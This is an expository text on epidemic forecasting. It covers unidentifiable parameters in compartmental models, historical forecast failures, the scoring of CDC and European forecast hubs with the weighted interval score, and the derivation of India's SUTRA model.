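Gallo's group ran the fit 500 times from different starting guesses and kept the 65 runs that matched the counts to within 2.5 percent. On average, these fits followed the counted groups closely but substantially overestimated infections without symptoms. The group then analysed the same data with a Bayesian method that initially treated all possible values of the coefficients as equally likely. It matched the counts just as well but substantially underestimated infections without symptoms. A health official with only the counts would have had no reason to distrust either estimate.

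With other coefficients, the group found epidemics in which the counts determined the hidden infections fairly well even though they could not determine the coefficients. They also found epidemics in which the counts determined the coefficients better, but a modest error in the coefficients still changed the hidden infections a great deal. A modeller therefore has to check the reliability of the particular quantity being forecast, and can't infer it from the uncertainty in β or γ.

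Gallo and colleagues also fitted a model with nine compartments to real data from Italy's first wave, from 24 February to 6 July 2020. The data were the numbers of people isolating at home, in hospital, recovered after a positive test, and dead. Of 500 fits, 40 matched these four series to within 1.4 percent, but those 40 gave widely different numbers of undetected infections. Gallo and colleagues called it questionable to choose policies with such a model. Since nobody knows the true number of undetected infections, the Italian test shows how much the fits disagree but not how wrong each one is.

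Purkayastha, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of five epidemiological models for transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in India*, fitted five models to data from India's first wave, covering 15 March to 15 October 2020, and compared their forecasts with the official counts up to 31 December. Four of the models forecast cumulative cases. Two extended SEIR models had average errors of about 2 percent, an extended SIR model 6.6 percent, and a simple curve with no transmission mechanism 6.9 percent. These percentages make all four models look more accurate than they were, because India had already reported more than 7 million of the year's eventual 10 million cases when the forecasts began. Active cases do not accumulate in this way, and the two models that forecast them had errors of 35 and 38 percent.

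The models' estimates of total infections differed far more. At the end of October, one model's estimate was 7.25 times the reported number, or about 59 million people, and another's was 4.54 times, or about 37 million. Both models fit reported cases closely, but a national blood survey had already estimated about 74 million infections by the middle of August. The survey would have been more useful to an official who wanted to know how many Indians were still susceptible.

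### How many people were already immune

The same ambiguity had caused a public dispute in Britain in March 2020. José Lourenço, Sunetra Gupta and colleagues at Oxford fitted an SIR model to the first two weeks of deaths in the UK and Italy. The estimated size of the epidemic depended on what share of the population was vulnerable to severe disease, which nobody knew. The model fitted the deaths with a share of either about 1 percent or about 0.1 percent. If the share was about 1 percent, then 36 to 40 percent of people in the UK had already caught the virus by 19 March, depending on R0. If it was about 0.1 percent, 68 percent had caught it, and the epidemic was close to running out of people to infect.

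Within months, evidence from outside the model contradicted the Oxford estimates. If only one person in a thousand was vulnerable to severe disease, the UK could have had at most about 67,000 severe cases, but its hospitals had admitted more patients than that by the summer. Blood tests published in late May suggested that about 7 percent of people in England had antibodies, far below even the lower Oxford estimate. The Oxford paper used the model well when it called for such surveys at once. It was less helpful as a guide to how far the epidemic had spread, because its estimates depended on a range of assumed severities that did not go high enough.

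Forecasts can also be too high because a model treats everyone alike. *Survival dynamical systems* attributes poor forecasts to such simplifications and cites a forecast of 30,000 SARS cases in China in four months, when the authorities reported fewer than 800. It also cites a 2014 projection by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention of 1.4 million Ebola cases in West Africa. That projection is weaker evidence against the model, because the agency presented it as a worst case and other governments then sent help.

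In 2020 Gabriela Gomes and colleagues built differences between people into a model of COVID-19. In their model, the herd immunity threshold, the share of people who must have been infected before infections start to fall without any measures, is

threshold = 1 − (1/R0)^(1/(1 + CV²))

when susceptibility differs between people. CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of susceptibility divided by its average. With R0 at 3, the threshold falls from 67 percent when everyone is equally susceptible to 20 percent when CV is 2. From first waves in several European countries, they estimated that thresholds were around 10 to 20 percent and suggested that some populations might be close to them.

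A larger CV with a weaker lockdown can produce much the same first wave as a smaller CV with a stronger lockdown, so it is hard to tell from the fit how much immunity slowed infections and how much the lockdown did. A modeller who attributes too much of the slowdown to immunity will underestimate the next wave.

Blood tests in May 2020 suggested that about 17 percent of Londoners had antibodies, which is within the estimated range, yet infections there rose steeply in December, by which time a more transmissible variant was spreading. With CV at 2, a rise in R0 from 3 to 4.5 lifts the threshold from 20 to 26 percent, so a supporter of the model could attribute the second wave to the variant. The wave is evidence against the forecast that there would be little further infection, but it doesn't show by itself that people varied less than Gomes and colleagues thought. They later raised their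 threshold estimate for the original virus to between 25 and 29 percent in England and Scotland.

### The effect of killing mosquito larvae

Kao and Eisenberg (2018), in *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model*, fitted a model to 32 weeks of reported cases from the 2010 dengue outbreak in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. In the model, mosquitoes and people infect each other through bites. The model also tracks mosquito larvae. Kao and Eisenberg estimated six coefficients from the case data and took the rest from earlier studies.

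The case counts determined R0 quite well but none of the six coefficients. Kao and Eisenberg picked two sets of coefficient values that fit the outbreak almost equally well, with R0 values of 1.30 and 1.33. They then simulated removing 10 percent of larvae every day, a common control measure. The outbreak barely shrank with one set and died out early with the other.

The difference comes from the fitted coefficients. In one set, larvae mature or die at a combined rate of 4.18 a day. A campaign that removes another 0.10 a day raises that rate by about 2 percent, and under the model's equations the adult mosquito population settles about 5 percent lower. In the other set the rate is 0.15 a day, so the same campaign raises it by two thirds, and the population settles about 63 percent lower. With R0 near 1.3, a lasting cut of about a quarter in mosquito numbers is enough to stop the outbreak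 from growing.

Knowing R0 therefore doesn't tell an official whether the campaign will work. More surveillance of mosquitoes may do little to help. When Kao and Eisenberg included noise-free simulated daily counts of larvae, adult mosquitoes and infected mosquitoes in the fit, the estimates hardly improved. They had to fix at least four of the six coefficients before they could estimate the others from the data, and suggested measuring some of the coefficients in the laboratory and the field.

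Basic biology favours the fit with the slower rate. A rate of 4.18 a day means that a larva spends less than six hours in the water, while a rate of 0.15 means about a week, which is much closer to how long these mosquitoes take to develop. The faster rate would be believable only if control teams were already killing nearly all the larvae. But the slower fit has adult mosquitoes living for only about 2.4 days, which is shorter than most estimates. The experiment shows that the outbreak's case counts were not enough to distinguish a useful campaign from a useless one. It doesn't show how well the campaign would have worked in Kaohsiung, because it has no observed outcome.

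### Bell curves and Gompertz curves

William Farr noticed in 1840 that epidemics tend to rise and fall symmetrically. Two American epidemiologists, Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir, applied this rule to AIDS in 1990. Their method assumes that the ratio of each year's cases to the previous year's shrinks by the same proportion every year, which produces a bell curve. Using US cases from 1982 to 1987, they estimated that each ratio was 0.8647 times the one before.

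The forecast multiplies each year's cases by a ratio, and the ratio itself is multiplied by 0.8647 each year. The curve rises from 19,333 cases in 1987 to 21,978 in 1988, a ratio of 1.137. The next ratio is 1.137 × 0.8647, or 0.983, which gives 21,604 cases in 1989, and the one after that is 0.85, which gives 18,363 in 1990. In 1995 only 921 people would develop AIDS, and the whole epidemic would total about 200,000 cases.

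The actual total had passed that figure by the end of 1991, when the authorities had reported 230,941 cases, according to *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold*. The bell curve implies about 8,600 new cases for 1992, but doctors diagnosed more than 70,000. Nishiura (2007), in *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan*, points out that critics had the evidence against the forecast almost immediately. A blood survey from the late 1980s implied that the number of Americans already carrying HIV was about five times the number the curve predicted would ever develop AIDS. Since people usually developed AIDS many years after infection, most of those diagnosed in the early 1990s had been infected before the forecast appeared.

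Forecasts made by fitting a curve without a mechanism did not necessarily fail over a shorter period. *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold* compares five other extrapolations of US cases, made with quadratic, cubic and logistic curves. They gave totals of 185,000 to 324,000 through 1991, a range that includes the true figure. But the range is wide, and forecasters could not tell from the case counts which curve to choose. Farr's rule gave about 183,000 through 1991, which was closer to the true figure than the highest of these forecasts. Its error kept growing after that because it assumed cases would fall as steeply as they had risen, and nothing about the spread of HIV justified that assumption.

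Forecasters in Japan made the opposite error. Nishiura describes how a government working group multiplied reported HIV infections by 5.1 to allow for people who had not been tested. The group derived this factor from the share of AIDS patients who already knew they were infected, about one in five, and assumed that infections would keep rising linearly. Its forecasts were too high for all three routes of transmission it studied. The mistake resembles fixing a model's reporting fraction from the wrong population, and the assumed linear rise carried the error forward.

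Michael Levitt, a Stanford biophysicist, applied the Gompertz curve, whose growth rate steadily shrinks, to COVID-19 in 2020. In February he forecast that China would end its first wave with about 80,000 cases and 3,250 deaths. By the middle of March China had reported 80,298 cases and 3,245 deaths. On 25 July he forecast that COVID-19 in the US would be over in four weeks with fewer than 170,000 reported deaths. The US passed 170,000 deaths in August and had reported about 350,000 by the end of the year.

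A Gompertz curve always levels off, so anyone who fits one to an epidemic will forecast its end. The final total is very sensitive to how fast growth is slowing. A total growing by 10 percent a day ends at 7.4 times its present value if that rate shrinks by 5 percent of itself daily, but at 12.2 times if it shrinks by 4 percent. China's lockdown was strict and stayed in place until very few infections remained, so the slowdown of February continued. In the US, people and state governments kept changing their behaviour and the virus was still spreading to places it had hardly reached in the spring, but Levitt's curve had no term for either.

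## Real-time forecasts scored against outcomes

A researcher who tests a model on a past wave knows how the wave ended and may unintentionally choose a model or starting date that fits that outcome. Forecasters who publish before anyone knows the outcome cannot do this. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has collected such forecasts for influenza since 2013 and for COVID-19 since April 2020. In these collections, compartmental models can be compared directly with methods that have no epidemic coefficients.

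### How a forecast hub works

A forecast hub is a public archive where research teams submit weekly forecasts in the same format. The CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which by May 2022 held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Teams could use any data and any method.

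Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, describe the rules for forecasting deaths. Each team gave 23 quantiles for the number of deaths a state would report in each of the coming weeks. If a team's 0.05 quantile is 60 deaths, the team sees a 5 percent chance of 60 or fewer. The 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles enclose a 50 percent range, which should contain the outcome half the time, and the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles enclose a 95 percent range. The hub asked teams to allow for every possible change in policy and behaviour. Most models made narrower assumptions, and only seven of the 28 that Cramer and colleagues evaluated explicitly assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period.

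The hub adds two forecasts of its own, a baseline and an ensemble. The baseline assumes no change, so its median for each future week is last week's count, and past week-to-week changes set the width of its ranges. A team that can't beat the baseline adds nothing useful to last week's count. The ensemble takes the median of all eligible models' values at each quantile. If three teams give medians of 80, 100 and 170 deaths for a state, the ensemble's median is 100. Until July 2020 the hub used the average, which would be 117 here because the high forecast raises it.

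### The weighted interval score

Hubs score forecasts mainly with the weighted interval score, or WIS, which charges a forecaster for wide ranges and for outcomes that fall outside them. Lower scores are better. Let y be the outcome, m the forecast median, and l and u the lower and upper ends of a range that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. With K ranges,

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + the sum over all ranges of (α/2 × (u − l) + miss)] / (K + ½)

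where "miss" is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the range, or zero if the outcome is inside. Each extra death of width costs 0.25 in a 50 percent range but only 0.025 in a 95 percent range.

Suppose two forecasters both expect 100 deaths and each gives only a 50 percent range, the first 80 to 120 and the second 60 to 140. If 150 people die, the first forecaster is penalized 25 for the error in the median, 10 for the width of the range and 30 because the outcome fell outside it. Dividing the total of 65 by 1.5 gives a score of 43.3.

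| Outcome | Score for the range 80 to 120 | Score for the range 60 to 140 |
|---|---|---|
| 110 deaths | 10.0 | 16.7 |
| 150 deaths | 43.3 | 36.7 |

The narrow range scores better when the outcome is close to the median and worse when it is far away. On average, forecasters score best by reporting their uncertainty honestly. With no ranges, the formula reduces to the distance between the median and the outcome, so the score is in the same units as the forecast.

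Scores are larger for more populous states, so evaluators usually report a relative weighted interval score (WIS), which compares a model with the baseline and adjusts for the difficulty of its forecasts. A relative WIS of 0.8 means 20 percent less error than the baseline. Evaluators also report coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside the stated ranges.

### US deaths

Cramer and colleagues scored forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. Eighteen of the 28 models beat the baseline. The ensemble had the lowest relative weighted interval score, 0.61, and its 95 percent ranges contained the outcome 90 percent of the time. Most single models gave ranges that were too narrow, and three had 95 percent ranges that contained fewer than 35 percent of outcomes. The ensemble made the best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only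 one that ranked in the top half more than three quarters of the time.

Errors grew with the horizon, and those of the baseline, which simply repeats last week's number, grew fastest. The baseline's average error score was 35.8 at one week and 70.1 at four weeks. Eleven models beat it at one week and 19 at four, and the best score was 30 percent below the baseline's at one week and 43 percent below at four. So the models were most useful relative to the baseline at four weeks, even though their own forecasts were less accurate than at shorter horizons. Errors kept growing beyond four weeks. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their scores at 20 weeks were 2.9 to 4 times as high as at one week, mostly because they had not allowed enough for later rises.

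Models tended to forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Forecasts that assume the latest growth rate will continue make these errors at the start of a wave, when growth is speeding up, and just after the peak. In selected waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95 percent ranges contained fewer than 80 percent of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95 percent, but only because the ranges were very wide.

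Cramer and colleagues point out that scoring forecasts only on the weeks before surges is misleading, because a forecaster who predicted a surge every week would score well.

### US cases and the withdrawal of official forecasts

Forecasts of cases did much worse than forecasts of deaths. People who die of COVID-19 have usually been counted as cases some weeks earlier, so current case counts help forecasters predict deaths. Routine surveillance provides no equally clear early signal for cases.

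*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* scored 9.7 million case forecasts made between July 2020 and December 2021. Only seven teams beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 did nationally. The ensemble was one of them, but even its 95 percent ranges contained fewer than half the outcomes in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. Most teams also did worse relative to the baseline in small counties than in states.

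The evaluation sorted weeks into rising, peak, falling and trough phases based on whether Rt was clearly above or below 1. Teams generally forecast too few cases during rises and too many during falls. When a forecast clearly predicted an increase, the week it described most often turned out to be a peak. In both rising and falling phases, the flat baseline outscored most teams despite having the wrong trend, because its ranges were wider. Only the ensemble and a combination of three machine-learning models beat the baseline in every phase. The team behind the combination set its weights by hand each week and stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before Delta and Omicron.

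In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95 percent ranges for the next week contained fewer than half of the states' outcomes. After similar misses in later surges, the CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, reported cases fell outside the 95 percent range in most places at every horizon, including one week.

A forecaster at the start of Omicron could have known exactly how fast cases grew in the previous month and still failed, because the new variant changed the growth rate. The number of coefficients in the model has little effect on this kind of error.

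### Europe

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control opened a similar hub in 2021. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the hub's first year, from March 2021 to March 2022, using forecasts from 48 models for 32 countries. The ensemble scored better than 83 percent of the participating models' forecasts of cases and 91 percent of their forecasts of deaths. Its advantage shrank for cases as the horizon lengthened from one week to four, but held steady for deaths. Taking the median of the models' forecasts worked better than averaging them, and this choice mattered more than whether models were weighted by past performance.

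Ensembles had a less clear advantage in smaller exercises in Germany and Poland. Thirteen teams forecast the autumn wave of 2020 under pre-registered rules. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that the ensemble did well, particularly on coverage, but did not clearly outperform the single models. Forecasting was easier in the following months because restrictions were fairly stable, and many models beat the baseline up to four weeks ahead. However, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found that the rebound in March 2021, caused by the Alpha variant, was hard to predict.

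### Compartmental and statistical models

Models of very different kinds forecast US deaths. In a selection from the evaluation by Cramer and colleagues, a model's type is a poor predictor of its score.

| Forecast | Method | Relative WIS | Outcomes inside the 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | median of all models | 0.61 | 90 percent |
| UMass-MechBayes | compartmental, with a changing transmission rate | 0.63 | 93 percent |
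| GT-DeepCOVID | machine learning | 0.75 | 84 percent |
| CMU-TimeSeries | statistical | 0.78 | 77 percent |
| IHME-SEIR | compartmental, combined with other methods | 0.79 | 59 percent |
| Baseline | no change | 1.00 | 88 percent |
| UCLA-SuEIR | compartmental | 1.37 | 31 percent |

The best single model, UMass-MechBayes, and one of the worst were both compartmental. Their forecast ranges differed far more than their equations did. UMass-MechBayes lets the transmission rate, β, drift over time, and its forecasts include uncertainty about future drift. This helps it forecast well a few weeks ahead, but its score doesn't measure whether its estimate of β is right.

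The longest record is for influenza. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten seasons of forecasts from the CDC's influenza hub. In the six seasons before the pandemic, when the hub forecast doctor visits for flu-like illness, statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning ones. In the four seasons from 2021/22 to 2024/25, when it forecast hospital admissions, no type of model was consistently better. The ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. Accuracy also tended to rise with the number of years a team had taken part. This suggests that skill in handling the data matters regardless of method, but it could equally mean that weak teams drop out.

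Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues (2024) judge compartmental models much more harshly in *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*. They studied forecasts that a University of Texas group made for the Austin area between August 2020 and April 2022, with a compartmental model that used mobile phone data to estimate how much people were mixing. For each of the 246 dates on which the group issued forecasts, Sudhakar and colleagues subtracted the actual number of hospital patients from the forecast number. They then compared dates when the number of patients had been rising over the previous two weeks with dates when it had been falling. Forecasts for twenty days ahead were too high by an average of 169 patients when made during rises and 43 when made during falls. The pattern was the same for intensive care and weaker for deaths.

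This finding is useful for this model because the test for a rise uses only past data, so the group could have spotted the bias and corrected it at the time. But Sudhakar and colleagues also claim that their conclusions apply to all compartmental models built from differential equations, which their method can't support. They tested one model in one metropolitan area, Austin, without a baseline or rival model, so their results don't show whether a statistical forecast would have done better there. They scored single-number forecasts and ignored ranges. They measured errors in numbers of patients, which naturally grow when hospitals are fuller. Their regressions treat forecasts of the same surge made a few days apart as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

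Their explanation is doubtful too. They mainly blame the assumption of random mixing, but that distorts an epidemic's final size more than a 20-day forecast. A misjudged link between phone data and transmission, which they also mention, seems a more likely cause. Austin also based its stages of restrictions partly on these forecasts, so some of the forecasts may have been too high because people and officials responded to them. And if the equations caused overforecasting in surges, the same error should appear in the national evaluations, but there most models forecast too low during rises.

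### Scoring scenario projections

Four-week forecasts are too short for many decisions, such as how many vaccine doses to order. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which opened in December 2020, therefore asks teams to project 3 to 24 months ahead under stated assumptions. Each round normally combines two uncertain factors, such as how fast people are vaccinated and whether there is a new variant. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* counts 16 rounds up to the June 2023 release, 11 of which varied vaccination.

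These projections are hard to score because at most one scenario can come true, and often none does. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* first compares the scenarios' assumptions about vaccination and variants with what happened, then tests the models on the weeks when a scenario stayed close to reality. Scenarios stayed close for 22 weeks on average, until an unanticipated variant made their assumptions wrong. In those weeks, the share of outcomes inside the ensemble's ranges was near its target, and the ensemble was more reliable than any single model.

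Unlike the forecast hub, the scenario hub pools the models' probabilities. Suppose one model's 95 percent range for hospital admissions is 80 to 120 and another's is 280 to 320. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 180 to 220, which is outside both models' ranges. Pooling gives about 80 to 320, which shows the disagreement. For projections several months ahead, that disagreement is much of what an official needs to know.

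This evaluation separates errors caused by wrong assumptions from errors in the models themselves. In spring 2021 the hub projected that cases would fall sharply by July, and faster if vaccination went well. Delta then drove cases up from July. A wrong assumption about variants caused that miss, so it isn't evidence that the models mishandled vaccination. Separating the errors also limits what the evaluation tells a reader, because a government has to deal with every week, including those the evaluation sets aside. The method works best for assumptions that can be checked against counts, such as doses given. Nobody publishes a comparable weekly figure for how careful people are being, so a model can do well or badly for reasons that the check on assumptions misses.

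The CDC still uses scenarios to look further ahead. Its *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* describes two COVID-19 scenarios, one with a new variant that partly escapes immunity. The modelling suggested that such a variant could change the height of the winter peak but not its timing.

### Did COVID-19 forecasting fail?

John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner argued in a 2020 article that forecasting for COVID-19 had failed. They blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, estimates that varied widely with small changes in the inputs, groupthink and selective reporting, and they objected that governments had imposed lockdowns based on such forecasts without weighing the harms. In March 2020 New York's governor cited projections that the state might need 140,000 hospital beds, but the number of COVID-19 patients in its hospitals peaked in April at under 19,000. Cripps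 and Tanner had helped check early forecasts by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, and found that the next day's deaths fell outside its 95 percent ranges up to 70 percent of the time.

Nassim Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo replied that single-number forecasts are the wrong thing to judge. Pandemics vary in size by factors of thousands, so the average outcome is a poor guide, and a government has to prepare for extreme cases even if its best guess is mild. In their view, a missed forecast does not justify relaxing precautions. Their argument supports precaution but not the forecasts, and Ioannidis and colleagues had already asked for full probability distributions instead of single numbers.

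A second reply is that many of the alleged failures were scenario projections whose assumptions did not come true. Critics of Ioannidis have made the same mistake with one of his calculations. In March 2020 he calculated that if 1 percent of Americans caught the virus and 0.3 percent of those died, about 10,000 people would die. The US passed that number in early April, and his critics have quoted it ever since as a failed forecast, although he had only assumed the infection rate.

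The hubs' results partly support both sides. Over a year and a half, the ensemble's death forecasts had 39 percent less error than the baseline, which is hard to call a failure. Case forecasts were unreliable exactly when officials needed them, and the CDC effectively acknowledged this by taking them down. But the results can't settle the argument about March 2020, because Cramer and colleagues' evaluation begins in late April, too late to catch the first rise in many places, and the forecasts that most angered the critics were made before then.

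Not all of those early failures came from compartmental models. Sudhakar and colleagues recount that IHME's first model fitted a statistical curve to deaths and did not model transmission. The institute added an SEIR component in May 2020. Its later forecasts had 21 percent less error than the baseline, though their 95 percent ranges still contained only 59 percent of outcomes.

### Forecasts without epidemic coefficients

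Several recent forecasting models don't represent how infection spreads. InfluPaint, for example, adapts a type of AI that generates images. It treats a flu season as an image, with places along one side and weeks along the other, and fills in the weeks that haven't happened yet so that the whole resembles the seasons it was trained on. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* reports that an early version ranked ninth of 17 in the CDC's real-time contest in 2022/23, and that its 50 percent ranges contained only 36 percent of outcomes. By 2024/25 it was among the top models.

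Pooling data has also improved forecasts. Most of one influenza entry's success came from a machine-learning method trained on several surveillance signals and many places together. Each state's season provides only one curve, so pooling fifty states over several years provides hundreds.

Europe's current hub, RespiCast, collects forecasts of flu-like illness and acute respiratory infection in 26 countries. Its ensemble beat the baseline and the individual models across most countries and rounds in 2023/24 and 2024/25, according to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026), though its prediction ranges tended to be too narrow. *Chronos-2* (2026) presents a general-purpose time-series forecasting model. Without special training on this task, the model beat the RespiCast ensemble at the longer horizons, most clearly for acute respiratory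 infection. It did so without β or γ, which the compartmental models in the ensemble use.

Comparisons like this one depend on which version of the data each forecaster used, because hospitals report late and correct their figures. If a state first reports 300 admissions for last week and later raises the number to 400, a forecaster working at the time starts from 300. Anyone who repeats the forecast a year later with the corrected data starts from 400 and appears more skilled.

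Google researchers made this mistake in a prominent test. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes their system, which uses a large language model to write forecasting programs, runs and scores them, and keeps revising the promising ones. Its forecasts of COVID-19 admissions in the 2024/25 season had an average WIS of 26, against 29 for the CDC ensemble. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026), Bracher and Funk grouped the forecasts by how much the last data point was later revised. Where the revision was 1 percent or less, Google's system and the CDC ensemble performed equally well. Where it was more than a quarter, Google's error was 31 percent lower. Nine of the 1,430 state-week combinations accounted for a fifth of the total advantage. Bracher and Funk conclude that virtually all of the gain came from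 the corrected data. Matching the CDC ensemble is still a strong result for programs written by a machine.

The same caution applies to InfluPaint's retrospective scores. In an earlier version of the paper, InfluPaint's error under the best settings was 6 percent below the CDC ensemble's in 2023/24 and 19 percent below it in 2024/25. Its developers called the comparison imperfect because they had produced the forecasts afterwards.

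During the 2025/26 season, Google submitted weekly forecasts of influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) from a revised system before the outcomes were known. The CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) lists it among the contributing teams. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of the system's programs matched or beat the CDC ensembles throughout. Bracher and Funk, who had found the flaw in the earlier test, note that it topped the leader board for all three diseases, but add that relative performance can change a lot from season to season. The CDC's RSV ensemble may also have been easier to beat, since the CDC warns in its *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) that single models can beat an ensemble, especially one with few members.

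InfluPaint and Chronos-2 support the view that a forecaster can do as well as the best combined models over a few weeks without estimating any epidemic coefficient. Google's system is a less clean test of forecasting without epidemiology, because some of its programs encode epidemiological theory and an automated judge checks that they follow it.

All these contests concern diseases that return each winter and have years of records. A forecaster in March 2020 had no past seasons of the new virus to learn from. RSV comes closest to testing that situation because it has fewer years of hospital data than influenza, and Martinson and colleagues report that their system coped with the scarcity. But RSV has a regular season, and the programs did not have to forecast a lockdown.

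## The SUTRA model and its two composite coefficients

Unlike the statistical forecasting models, the Indian model SUTRA keeps the epidemic equations. It reduces their unknowns to two composite coefficients and estimates these by regression from daily case counts. Its best-known authors are Manindra Agrawal, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, Madhuri Kanitkar, a doctor and army general, and Mathukumalli Vidyasagar, an engineer at the Indian Institute of Technology Hyderabad. The three had already published a different model in 2020, and news reports often use the name SUTRA for both.

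### The 2020 model

India's Department of Science and Technology set up the National Supermodel Committee to produce a national "supermodel". The committee's paper, *Indian Supermodel for Covid-19 Pandemic*, starts from a blood survey in Delhi in July 2020. About 23.5 percent of people had antibodies, but the city had recorded only about 55,000 recoveries. In a population of 20 million, that is about 85 infections for every recorded recovery.

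To account for the gap, the committee split susceptible people into those who would develop symptoms if infected and those who would not. The coefficient ε was the share of susceptible people in the first group. The model assumed that infected people in both groups passed on the virus equally easily and stayed infectious equally long. It also assumed that the authorities detected everyone with symptoms, and The Week's *For pandemic oracles, the novel coronavirus has been a tough nut* (2021) identifies this assumption as the unrealistic one.

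Both groups have the same β and γ, so adding their equations together gives the ordinary SIR model, as the committee's note shows. The note also explains why the estimate of ε rose gradually, even though ε was supposed to be a fixed share of people. The epidemic began in a small part of the country, but the model divided its counts by the whole population. The committee therefore advised estimating the coefficients again for each stage of lockdown.

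Somdatta Sinha, a biologist at the Indian Institute of Science Education and Research in Kolkata, criticised the model in a letter to the *Indian Journal of Medical Research*, which had published the model. She argued that two groups with identical equations are just two SIR models side by side, and that a modeller could add any number of further groups. She also saw no scientific reason for ε to change within one population, except to fit the data.

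Agrawal, Kanitkar and Vidyasagar (2021), in their *Authors' response*, conceded the first point ("We are aware of this shortcoming") and said that another model was on its way. They said they had avoided an older model, which treats the two groups differently, because one of its coefficients was too sensitive to the data for forecasting. They added that their own model had given an accurate projection for more than 90 days. On ε, they replied that the purpose of changing any coefficient is to fit and explain the data. This doesn't answer Sinha, because a better fit doesn't explain why a fixed share of people would vary. The committee's point about geographical spread would have been a better reply. They dismissed as opinion her complaint that the model ignored under-reporting, though their next model was built around undetected cases.

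The 90 days were also an easy test because β and reach changed little. The group later estimated that β stayed between 0.16 and 0.19 from late August 2020 to early February 2021, and that reach rose only from 0.36 to 0.45.

### The fundamental equation

SUTRA stands for Susceptible, Undetected, Tested positive and Removed, with "Approach" supplying the last letter. Agrawal and colleagues set out the version described here in October 2022. Infected people now belong to one of two groups that behave differently. Those who test positive (T) isolate and infect nobody, while undetected people (U) cause all new infections. With each group as a share of the people the epidemic can reach, the equations are

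dS/dt = −β × S × U

dU/dt = (1 − ε) × β × S × U − γ × U

dT/dt = ε × β × S × U − γ × T

Here ε is the reporting fraction. The equations place detected people in T on the day of infection, although they test positive some days later. Agrawal and colleagues justify this by arguing that new cases don't change dramatically over a few days. That is reasonable in a slow epidemic, but at 7 percent growth a day, cases rise by 40 percent in five days.

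The next step is to eliminate the variables that cannot be counted. T and U lose people at the same rate and gain new infections in the ratio ε to 1 − ε, so U soon equals T × (1 − ε)/ε. Substituting this into the expression for new detected cases, ε × β × S × U, gives β × (1 − ε) × S × T. The susceptible share S is what remains after subtracting everyone infected so far. That total is the cumulative number of detected cases divided by ε, plus a constant, c.

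The constant c is zero while ε keeps its starting value, and is needed once detection changes. Suppose the authorities have found 1,000 cases out of 10,000 infections by detecting one in ten. If they then start detecting one in five, dividing 1,000 by the new fraction gives only 5,000 infections, and c adds back the missing 5,000.

Let C be the cumulative number of detected cases, and let T now be a number of people. The result, which Agrawal and colleagues call the fundamental equation, can be written as

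new detected cases tomorrow = b × T × (1 − C / (q × population))

with the two composites

b = β × (1 − ε) × (1 − c)

q = ε × ρ × (1 − c)

The paper writes the two composites, b and q, as β̃ and ρ̃. When few infections are detected and c is zero, b is close to the transmission rate, and q is the reporting fraction times the reach. Detected cases can't exceed q times the population while the composites stay the same.

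### Estimating the composites

Dividing the fundamental equation by T shows that the ratio of tomorrow's new cases to today's active cases should fall in a straight line as C rises. Suppose a city has 50,000 active cases on a day when it has detected 200,000 in total, and finds 10,000 new ones the next day, a ratio of 0.20. Later it has 80,000 active cases and a total of 600,000, and finds 8,000 new ones the next day, a ratio of 0.10. The line through these two points is at 0.25 when C is zero and reaches zero when C is 1 million, so b is 0.25 and the ceiling is 1 million. With real data, Agrawal and colleagues fit the line by linear regression over many days, using seven-day averages because laboratories test less at weekends.

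The regression needs a series for active cases, and official ones are unreliable. Countries disagree about when a patient counts as recovered, and the UK published no such figures. The group therefore calculates the series by adding each day's new cases to nine tenths of the previous day's active cases. This fixes γ at 0.1, an average infectious period of ten days. The group chose this value after reviewing studies of how long infections last. As with epidemics A and B, the choice has little effect on the forecast of next week's cases but changes R0.

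Two features of the method make the estimates look more certain than they are. The group judges each fit by R², which here compares the squared errors with the squared size of the active-case series, so an equation that misses by 10 percent every day still scores 0.99. When a series is short or erratic, the regression can return impossible negative values. The group then switches to a second method, which chooses positive values that give both terms of the equation nearly equal weight in reducing the error. This method produces an estimate of the ceiling even early in a wave, when the counts provide little information about it.

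### Many epidemics with the same detected cases

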